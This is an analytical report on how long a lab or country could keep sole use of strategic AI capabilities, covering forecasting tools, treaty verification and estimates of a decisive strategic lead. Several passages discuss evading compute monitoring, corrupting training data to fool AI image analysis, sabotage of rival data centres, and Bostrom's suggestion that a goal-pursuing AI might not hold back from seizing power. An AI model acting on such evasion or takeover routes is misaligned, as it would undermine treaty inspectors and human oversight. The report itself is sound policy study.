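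A small lead in forecasting is worth most to someone who makes many similar decisions. The founder of a forecasting start-up told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A foreign ministry makes far fewer decisions of that kind, so its gains would be smaller and depend more on luck.

Average scores can also hide large differences on single questions. In the spring tournament, the human professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that the two teams' average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A good average would be of little help to a government that had relied on a wrong forecast about whether an ally would honour a treaty.

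*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how a small gap in capability could suddenly become decisive. Some offers look good several moves ahead but turn out badly after that. A side whose AI can plan six moves ahead could use such an offer to trap an opponent who can plan only five. This is plausible for bargaining, but nobody has yet shown it in real negotiations.

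### How a rival would notice

A government may never find out that a rival has a better forecasting tool, because forecasts leave no trace unless someone acts on them. In markets, however, a trader would notice the competition quickly. The founder who made $2 million said that other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the same profits.

In negotiations, the losing side sees only an opponent that makes good offers and concedes little. Japan was in this position when American codebreakers were reading its telegrams. In Project Deal, people represented by the weaker model got worse prices, but they rated their deals about as fair as people represented by the stronger model did.

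Statistics would reveal a rival's better bargaining tool only slowly. Suppose two equally strong governments each win half of the disputed points, and a better tool raises one government's share to 60%. The other would need about 150 independent points to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level. A large trade agreement might contain that many, but negotiators trade one point for another, so the results are not independent. The other government might do better to record its own tool's forecast of each outcome and check whether the results are consistently worse than forecast.

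### How long governments take to adopt such tools

Former officials tend to see adoption as harder than the technology. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert said the problem was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. OpenAI sells AI to governments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the record supports it.

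American intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market in 2010, and their research agency began a large public forecasting tournament in 2011. The tournament identified the first superforecasters within about two years. But the agencies closed the internal market in 2020, and its forecasts never became a routine part of analysts' work. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, who studied the case, mainly blame bureaucratic obstacles rather than poor accuracy. Britain opened a forecasting platform for its own officials in 2020, almost nine years after the American tournament began.

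General AI tools have spread faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and three years later, in December 2025, the US Defense Department opened a service offering commercial chatbots to all its staff. More than a million people used it within a few months, so most of the delay came before staff had access. But using a chatbot to draft a memo is a much smaller change than relying on a forecast to decide whether to walk out of talks.

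Testing adds to the delay. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new system, and a forecast about next year's treaty cannot be checked for a year. The 99 questions that both bots and professionals answered in the spring tournament were too few to show which team was better. Testing a tool on past events is quicker, but if a model's training data includes the outcomes, it cannot reliably forecast without using them.

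Even an accurate probability may not help a minister much. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI could help by answering such questions in detail. The view in Astral Codex Ten is more pessimistic, because governments already ignore advice that experts agree on.

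Slow adoption affects both sides, so what counts is the difference between them. If the follower gets a working tool *L* months after the leader, and the two governments take *A*₁ (leader) and *A*₂ (follower) months to put theirs to use, the leader is the only user for

*L* + *A*₂ − *A*₁ months.

If a rival gets a forecasting or bargaining tool six months after the leader, and needs 30 months to put it into use while the leader needs 18, the leader has 18 months of sole use. If the rival needs only 12 months, because it has watched the leader or has fewer officials to convince, both start using the tool at the same time.

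## Verification tools: sensors, site access and acceptance by both sides

A monopoly on AI verification tools would probably be worth less than one on forecasting or bargaining tools. A government won't accept findings from a tool it cannot examine, so rivals who want to check compliance with a treaty have to share the tool. A country could still keep a tool secret for its own monitoring. Its lead would then last until a rival had a comparable model and comparable data.

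To verify something, a government has to collect signals, interpret them and convince others that its interpretation is right. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, analysts identified the missiles, and the US ambassador showed the UN Security Council the pictures, which were clear enough to convince most people. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the council satellite pictures of what he called Iraqi chemical weapons sites. Several members doubted his interpretation, which turned out to be wrong.

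### What AI adds

AI helps verification mostly by interpreting data such as satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a 2025 test of a program that looks for data centres in these images. The program found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

Small data centres are hard to find because they can use ordinary cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A better image-recognition model would not help much if nothing in the image sets the building apart.

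False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a country has ten hidden data centres among a million ordinary buildings. A program that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand would list about 1,009 addresses, of which nine are right. *AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection* (Oxford, 2025) reports that commercial software identifies ships, aircraft and vehicles in radar images with over 90% accuracy, though this is the sellers' own figure. That accuracy would be enough to count aircraft at a known base, but not to search a whole country.

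Seismologists who watch for secret nuclear tests have the same trouble. Software combines signals from many stations into a list of possible events, which experts then check. In the data behind *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), experts rejected more than 58% of the automatic events. The software often combines unrelated signals from distant stations. One sign of this mistake is that a station that should have detected the event recorded nothing. According to the paper, any automatic decision must be explainable in terms of the physics experts already use.

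In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025), Kharita, Denolle and colleagues trained models to distinguish earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise in the American Pacific Northwest. Neural networks that used images of a signal's frequencies as input performed best and were fast enough for real-time use. But none of the signals came from a disguised nuclear test. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) warns that opponents could deceive AI analysis of satellite images, for example by corrupting the training data.

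### Who has the data

A rival whose general model is two to ten months behind could probably learn to interpret the data equally well about as quickly as it could match a forecasting tool. Getting equivalent data may be easy or almost impossible, depending on the source.

Satellite images are now easy to buy. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and images with 50-centimetre detail show most of the main features of a large data centre. At the lowest price, photographing a hundred sites of ten square kilometres each once a month would cost $180,000 a year. Heat images are also for sale. SatVu (2025), a British company, published one that showed activity at a large bitcoin data centre in Texas. A side that was better at interpreting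 such images would keep that advantage only as long as it had better software, unless the seller cut off its rival, as American companies did with images of the Gulf in 2026.

Much of the other evidence is public. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. A rival could repeat this work. Similarly, the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban sends its stations' recordings to all member countries.

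*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that need little or no help from the monitored country from those that need its permission or special rules about chips. A treaty between equals would normally give both sides the same inspection rights. Access to chip production records is less equal. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The US could probably get these companies' records and China probably could not, but China has the same advantage with Huawei's factories. Neither government could make up for missing records with a better AI model.

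### Why the other side has to be able to examine the tool

If an American AI tool reported that a warehouse in China held 20,000 undeclared chips, and the US government refused to explain how the tool worked, China could deny the charge and other governments could not check it. Chinese experts already complain about American safety tests on similar grounds. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong objects that Claude Mythos was judged dangerous mainly on the basis of standards that American institutions wrote for American products, with little openness about who did the assessment.

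The monitored country also has reason to fear that the equipment will collect more than the treaty allows. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had accepted inspections because it had lost a war. A victor can sometimes impose equipment that the other side cannot examine, but neither the United States nor China can do this to the other.

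The best argument against sharing a monitoring tool is that a country with a copy can practise fooling it. This is a good reason for a country to keep its own tool secret, and a secret tool can still support a treaty. Its owner could use it to decide where to request an inspection, and the inspectors could then collect evidence that everyone can check. Having the tool might also make its owner more willing to sign a treaty, though the other side would not have the same reassurance.

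### The seismic network of the 1960s

In 1958 and 1959 American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to discuss how well seismographs could detect underground nuclear tests. Stations used different instruments, which made their recordings hard to compare. By 1959 political aims were also influencing both sides' scientific arguments, according to *Seismograph diplomacy* (Lund Jacobsen, 2020). The United States then began giving identical seismographs to stations around the world. It installed the first in 1961, and the network grew to 75 stations by 1964 and about 120 at its peak.

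Tripathy-Lang and Bohon report in *Global seismographic networks part I* that the expert panel behind the idea recommended a budget of $18 million a year, when American seismology had been getting about $0.7 million. Other scientists could easily obtain the recordings. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* explains that the recordings also made it possible to identify smaller explosions, because the instruments picked up weak surface waves well. An earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size.

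The United States gave up exclusive use of these recordings but got data from many countries in return. It did not tell the host countries the network's full surveillance purpose, and the US Air Force ran a separate, classified network.

The Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, did not join the shared network. Its allies also stayed out, as did China and France. According to a report from the US National Academies, the Soviet Union had its own network with different instruments. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Many American estimates of the size of Soviet tests were too high because they relied on experience in Nevada, where the rock weakens the signal more than it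 does in Kazakhstan.

In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the 1974 treaty entered into force in 1990. Better relations probably did at least as much as the measurements to bring that about. But the Soviet Union took part in the joint experiment after staying out of a network that the Americans had designed alone.

### Equipment for checking warheads

To confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, an inspector needs to measure it, but the measurements could reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host then worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to pass everything.

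In 2007, Britain and Norway began designing a battery-powered box that checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed level (Norway and the United Kingdom, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015). The team tested it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, and wrote its software in two programming languages to see which was easier to check. After eight years of work by two friendly countries, the box could answer one yes-or-no question in a laboratory, and both governments still called it a research tool. Britain and the United States had worked together on warhead verification for 15 years when the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) described developing advanced equipment as a task for the future.

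Modern chips make a verification device hard to trust, because their components are too small for an X-ray to reveal a hidden change. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for verifying warheads that has no digital chips in its measuring path. It is built from about 500 ordinary parts that an inspector can X-ray or take apart. The device sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Each type of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and neutrons with more energy arrive sooner, so the circuit counts only those that arrive within agreed periods. It could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Only 15 of the parts carry the sensitive signal, but nobody has yet worked out how to certify the whole system.

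Another method avoids recording the secret at all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) develops an idea by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston. As a simplified example, suppose a real warhead would add 600 counts to a detector. The host secretly loads 400 counts into two detectors beforehand. The inspector decides at random which detector goes behind a known warhead and which behind the object under test, and both should end at 1,000. A host that adjusts one detector to hide a fake has a 50% chance of being caught, because the inspector may put that detector behind the real warhead. After *n* rounds the chance of escaping is

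1 / 2^*n*,

or about 3% after five rounds. Both sides can know exactly how this test works, because it depends on the inspector's random choices and not on a secret method.

An advanced AI model would be much harder to examine than any of this equipment. It has billions of weights that nobody fully understands, and it runs on the kind of chip that Kowitt and colleagues wanted to avoid. If two rivals agreed to use one, they would probably prefer an open-weight model to a better closed model belonging to one of them, because both could test the open-weight model for as long as they liked.

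### Verifying an agreement on AI

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A binding agreement looks much further off. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argued in July that one is probably not possible now and that each country should work on safety in parallel. But interest in verification technology is growing. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In November a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026),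 which calls for research on verification that both countries can trust.

The most detailed proposals would limit how much computing power a developer can use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would set the limit at 10²⁴ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶, a hundred times as much. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could reach the proposed limit in about a month, and a data centre of that size looks like many other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a government deliberately hid its chips. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory onwards.

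They would also have to check what the known chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting in which a data centre declares its jobs and inspectors rerun some of them on computers that both sides trust. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the other 360,000 would allow about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is half the proposed limit, so two such months would be enough to break it.

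*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things such as power use. Both sides would vet the devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. One exception is software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power and network use. It has been 95% accurate with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to cheat.

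| Method | Estimated time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | None, if the host allows access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| One design for a secure monitoring processor, added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread widely | Ansari |

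The hardware estimates are probably optimistic. Scher and Thiergart made theirs in November 2024, and 17 months later Ansari still listed such processors among the methods without working prototypes. The estimates also cover mainly engineering, and the British and Norwegian experience suggests that convincing both sides to trust a device can take longer than building it.

By Ansari's figures, built-in meters would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. The best AI followers are currently less than a year behind the leader. A leader that wanted to negotiate limits on AI while still ahead would therefore have to rely on inspectors, informants and its own intelligence agencies.

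## How large and lasting a lead would have to be to be decisive

Published estimates of how long an AI lead must be to become decisive range from a few months to about five years. The shorter estimates assume that AI will soon make technology in general advance at least ten times faster, while the longer ones allow for the time it takes to build weapons. American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a lead that would be decisive only if progress became much faster and the lead did not shrink.

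Definitions of "decisive" also differ. For Bostrom, a lead is decisive if it would let the holder dominate the whole world, whether or not the holder tries to. Others ask whether the leader could disarm a nuclear rival, or become a hundred times richer.

### A lead compared with the length of the takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is compared with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days, almost any lead is decisive, because the first project finishes before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at once and none gets far ahead.

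He illustrates the cases in between with a takeoff of one year. AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start becomes superintelligent in month 12, and the follower reaches the crossover in month 15. If each stage took four times as long, the follower would reach the crossover in month 42, six months before the leader became superintelligent.

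On this argument, the lead has to last longer than the last stage, which runs from the crossover to superintelligence. Nobody knows how long that stage would take. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. He also assumed that a superintelligent system could turn its ability into power in the months before a rival system appeared.

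### Kokotajlo's case that a slow takeoff is enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive lead. He took his idea of a slow takeoff from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo compared countries with the Elo ratings that rank chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. His example was Germany in 1939 fighting the world of 1910. If technology advances *s* times faster than it did then, the lead a country needs is

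30 / *s* years,

which is three years when *s* is 10 and about four months when *s* is 100.

Kokotajlo had a simple model of how a project might get far ahead. In it, each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. The leader can use everything the others publish as well as its own secrets, so it can stay ahead even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a slow takeoff would give one project a decisive lead.

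Christiano objected that a project refusing to sell its technology would earn less and fall behind competitors that sold theirs. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could pay for several years of secrecy, as Google's parent was then doing for DeepMind. He accepted that this would be harder in a fast-growing economy, where rich investors might soon become relatively poor, but thought a government could tax that economy to pay for a secret project. Another commenter suggested selling a service without revealing how it works. AI labs now do this with closed models, though distillation limits the protection this gives them.

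Other objections concerned the figure of 30 years. One was that it came from very large countries, whereas an AI project spending a billion dollars a year would be only about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's income when he landed there, and ruled the country three years later. One commenter doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have found enough fuel in 1910 to keep its tanks moving. Kokotajlo thought it could have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there, but admitted that he was no historian.

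In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he changed his mind because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake none of these critics had found. If a leader has 12 secret ideas and its rival discovers one idea a month, the leader is a year ahead. If published research then makes everyone discover ideas ten times faster, the same 12 ideas give a lead of only about five weeks.

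The correction matters for today's lags because, if progress speeds up equally for everyone, the actual lead shrinks as fast as the required lead. A seven-month lead is about a fiftieth of 30 years, and it would still be about a fiftieth of what the leader needed. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible, for example if one company was doing 30% of the important research when the takeoff began. Christiano had already agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

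### RAND's model of a lead that widens by itself

A short lead could still become decisive if the leader sped up more than everyone else. Sytsma simulated this for two economies, a leader and a follower. The leader has what he calls a decisive economic advantage when its gains pay for further gains and the gap widens until the follower cannot realistically close it.

The model tracks three gaps. The technology gap *x* measures how good each side's AI is, the deployment gap *z* how widely each side uses it, and the hardware gap *h* how many chips and data centres each has to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means that the two are equal. With some letters simplified, the yearly changes are

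*x*′ = *p* + *ax* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

*z*′ = *q* + *ρx* + *bz* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

*h*′ = *r* + *μy* + *ch*,

where *y* is the gap in income per person.

The letters *p*, *q* and *r* represent the leader's temporary head start. When *a*, *b* and *c* are negative, the follower gradually catches up by copying and investing. A positive *a* means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (*β*), uses AI more as it gets better (*ρ*), and buys more hardware as its income rises (*μ*). If the leader has too little hardware for the use it wants, *τ* limits deployment.

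A lead can therefore grow even when the follower is good at copying. If *a* and *b* are negative and hardware is plentiful, the lead grows whenever

*βρ* > *ab*.

For example, if each gap would close at 20% a year on its own, *ab* is 0.04, and values of *β* and *ρ* just above 0.2 are enough to make the lead grow. The leader can create a similar loop by spending its extra income on chips.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each with randomly chosen values. The simulations covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and economies in which investment responds quickly or slowly. The table averages the results for the two kinds of economy.

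| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap stays under 100-fold | Leader becomes 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The length of the head start made almost no difference to whether the lead faded. It mainly affected how large a growing lead had become after 20 years. In the middle group, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, which hardly counts as dominance.

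A head start in this model is a period in which outside advantages widen the gaps, at a rate chosen at random for each run. At a rate in the middle of the range, a three-month head start puts the leader's technology about 13% ahead. This is different from a three-month lag, so the table doesn't mean that such a lag gives a 42% chance of dominance.

Of the 2,024 runs in which the leader became 100 times richer, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Of the other 82, the main cause was the leader's spending on hardware in 80 and the loop between using AI and improving it in two. With a positive *a*, the leader took about ten years on average to reach that lead. The other routes usually took longer.

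### What drives the result

The most important assumption is the range for *a*. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so *a* was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, which means the technology gap widens by itself. About 78% of those runs ended with a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. When *a* was negative, the lead faded more than half the time. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion of this kind a 10% chance should therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases, rather than the half shown in the table.

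The upper limit of 0.50 is also mostly a guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement would matter for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader despite copying. Nobody has measured that last share, and in the model it determines how quickly the gap can grow.

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Full-stack denial, which restricts the leader's chips and slows its research, prevented a hundredfold gap in only 3% to 12% of runs with a positive *a*, depending on how strong the policy was. It worked in 30% to 93% of the other runs, but there were only about 80 of these. A milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, worked in less than 1% of runs with a positive *a* and at most 19% of the others.

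Strong denial worked better when the follower acted earlier, and it stopped about a quarter of the runs with a positive *a* if the follower began soon enough. The policy was weak partly because Sytsma set its strongest version to lower *a* by only 0.06, when *a* could be as high as 0.50.

The model also assumes that AI can do all human work, that its owners never lose control of it, and that *a* and the other rates stay the same for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would grow large and then stop growing. He also says that economic dominance would not by itself let the leader force anyone to do anything.

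### Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in 2024 that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He put that advantage at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

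His estimate depends on superintelligence compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thought a few months could be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He expected the leader's lead, measured in time, to stay the same during this acceleration, so Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, unless the follower cannot speed up in the same way.

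The Gulf War is also a favourable example. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, while a country that has just designed a better drone still needs factories to build it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The United States had a similar technological advantage in Afghanistan from 2001, because most of its opponents' serious weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s, but it still failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

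### How long it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, by finding submarines and shooting down missiles. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, works through what this would require and estimates that it would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead in AI. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and requires only AI that can do most programming and design work, not superintelligence.

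If an attacker struck by surprise in peacetime, most of the rival's weapons would be in known places, such as silos, ports and garrisons. The attacker would also have to find the few submarines at sea and intercept anything that survived. Interception is probably the hardest part. According to pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, it takes six interceptors to be 99% sure of stopping one warhead, so 44 are enough to do that for about seven warheads. A weakened counterattack might still involve a few dozen missiles, each possibly carrying several warheads.

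The post's plan calls for thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, which would take three to five years to build. Even that many interceptors would probably fail against an undamaged arsenal. The analysis is qualitative, partly because much of the evidence is classified. Its largest uncertainty is whether AI can cut the cost of production as well as the cost of design.

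The rival would not stand still during those years. Suppose the leader needs *B* months to build its system, and the rival needs *C* months to build an effective defence once it has equally good AI. For the leader to finish first, its lead in AI must be longer than

*B* − *C* months.

If *B* is 24 to 60 months and *C* is 12, the lead has to be one to four years. The value of *C* is only an illustration. The rival could start earlier, because it could build more warheads or keep more submarines at sea without advanced AI, and it would have plenty of warning, since nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The best counterargument in the post is that the side with better AI could answer each new defence faster and more cheaply than the other side could build it.

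### Four years alone with the atomic bomb

The United States was the only nuclear power for 49 months but did not come to dominate the world, partly because it had too few bombs. This is the best historical evidence that a lead of a few years may not be decisive. According to the post on nuclear strikes, the period when the United States might have been able to disarm the Soviet Union came in the 1950s, after the monopoly had ended.

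The American government was also unwilling to do everything its weapons allowed. Some people wanted it to use the advantage while it lasted, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Bostrom suggests that human leaders hold back in such situations because they dislike risk, are unsure of their own strength and have to persuade other people, and that an AI system pursuing its own goals might not hold back.

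The comparison is weaker for AI models, which are much quicker to copy than bombs, unless the advantage depends on new weapons that the holder still has to manufacture.

### Sabotage before the lead pays off

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the leader's main problem is that rivals would attack the project before it succeeded. A rival that expected to end up at the leader's mercy would have little to lose by attacking. It would feel just as threatened if it thought the leader might lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists between the United States and China.

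A rival could begin by spying on the developer's staff and messages. It could then secretly damage training runs, for example by making chips fail more often, and later openly attack a data centre's cooling or power. The last steps would be missile strikes on data centres and threats against unrelated targets. The leader could bury its data centre for protection, but hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues also estimate that burying it would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

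If they are right, no lead is long enough for a project that rivals can see and reach. The leader would have to finish before anyone noticed, so the hidden part of its lead would matter most. For leading labs, that part is now probably one to three months.

Rivals probably would not act as reliably as this argument requires. The paper mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage may also only delay the leader, as the Stuxnet computer worm delayed Iran's uranium enrichment. And a leader with better hacking tools could lengthen its lead by sabotaging its followers.

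A forecasting or bargaining tool would be a less likely target because it could run in an ordinary data centre among many other services. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to distinguish such uses from projects that threaten other countries' survival. A monopoly on such a tool could be valuable without being decisive in any of these senses, since a government can win better treaty terms without dominating the other side.

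### The thresholds beside today's lags

The table uses seven months, the average American lead over China. A single lab's lead is often shorter, as Anthropic's was with Claude Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | Lead required | Would seven months be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Longer than the last stage of the takeoff, which takes 3 months in his example | Yes, if that stage takes less than seven months |
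| Kokotajlo, before his correction | 4 months to 3 years | Only if technology advances over 50 times faster than in the past and the lead does not shrink |
| Aschenbrenner | 1 to 3 years, or months if AI improves itself very quickly | Only if AI improves itself very quickly |
| Sytsma | No fixed length | Possibly, if the technology gap widens by itself |
| pimpale | 2 to 5 years to prepare a disarming strike | No, unless the rival is very slow to respond |
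| The American atomic monopoly | More than 4 years | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No length is enough if rivals can sabotage the project in time | No, unless rivals fail to notice or act |

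## Combining the evidence into an estimate

A lab that released a strategic AI capability now would probably be the only lab with it for about a month and a half. The United States, counting all its labs together, would probably be the only country with it for about five and a half months. Both figures are averages based on rough rates. Any time the capability is kept secret before release makes the monopoly longer, but officials may need the whole period to learn to use it.

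The calculation has six steps.

1. Choose the holder, and the events that start and stop the clock.
2. List the ways the monopoly could end.
3. Estimate how often each would happen per year.
4. Combine those rates into an average length.
5. Add the hidden lead.
6. Subtract the time the holder needs to put the tool to use.

### Adding the rates

Suppose one American lab holds the monopoly, which lasts from the capability's release until a rival has a working version. All three rates below are judgements.

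| How the monopoly ends | Rate per year | Average wait if nothing else could end it | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival closed lab matches it | 6 | 2 months | 73% |
| An open-weight follower matches it | 2 | 6 months | 24% |
| Someone steals the weights | 0.2 | 5 years | 2% |

If the rates are constant and the causes independent, the rates add up and the average length is

1 / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + *λ*₃) years.

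The rates sum to 8.2 per year, so a single lab's monopoly lasts 1.5 months on average. If the United States as a whole holds the monopoly, a rival American lab no longer ends it, so the sum falls to 2.2 per year and the average rises to 5.5 months. Half of such national monopolies would end within 3.8 months, and 11% would last more than a year.

The rate for rival labs is based on how long models stay at the top of the ECI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. If the rate is constant, that median implies about five changes a year, though some may be a lab overtaking its own model. Dated scores from Epoch AI make it possible to count only changes between companies. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro each led the index until another company's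 model overtook them after 103, 23, 56, 14 and 14 days. The average is 42 days, or almost nine changes a year, but most of the differences in score were within the margin of error. Six a year is a compromise between the two estimates.

A rate of two a year for open-weight followers corresponds to a lag of six months, the middle of the usual range of four to eight. Other estimates differ widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on a public index, while Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at six to 18 months throughout the history of these models. With lags of 3.4 and 18 months, the country's monopoly would last an average of three and 14 months, respectively.

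The rate for theft is a guess. Doubling it shortens the lab's monopoly by a day and the country's by about two weeks.

The estimate doesn't need a separate rate for falling costs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes that any AI lead will last, points out that the price of running a model fell 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. But cheaper computing ends a monopoly by helping followers, and their measured lags already include that help.

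### What independence means here

In the statistics lecture notes *Competing Risks*, Rodríguez (2001) explains that the rates of individual causes, measured while all the causes are operating, always add up to the overall rate. Independence matters when a forecaster removes one cause and assumes that the rates of the others stay the same. Analysts cannot test that assumption if they can observe only the first cause to occur.

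In AI, observers can usually also see when later followers catch up. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview months after GPT-5.5 had matched it. But the two events may be linked, because American agencies allege that Z.ai trained on GPT-5.5's answers. The 5.5-month figure therefore applies to a country whose labs keep selling their models. If all those labs stopped selling them, foreign followers would probably take longer.

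### Lags as fixed delays

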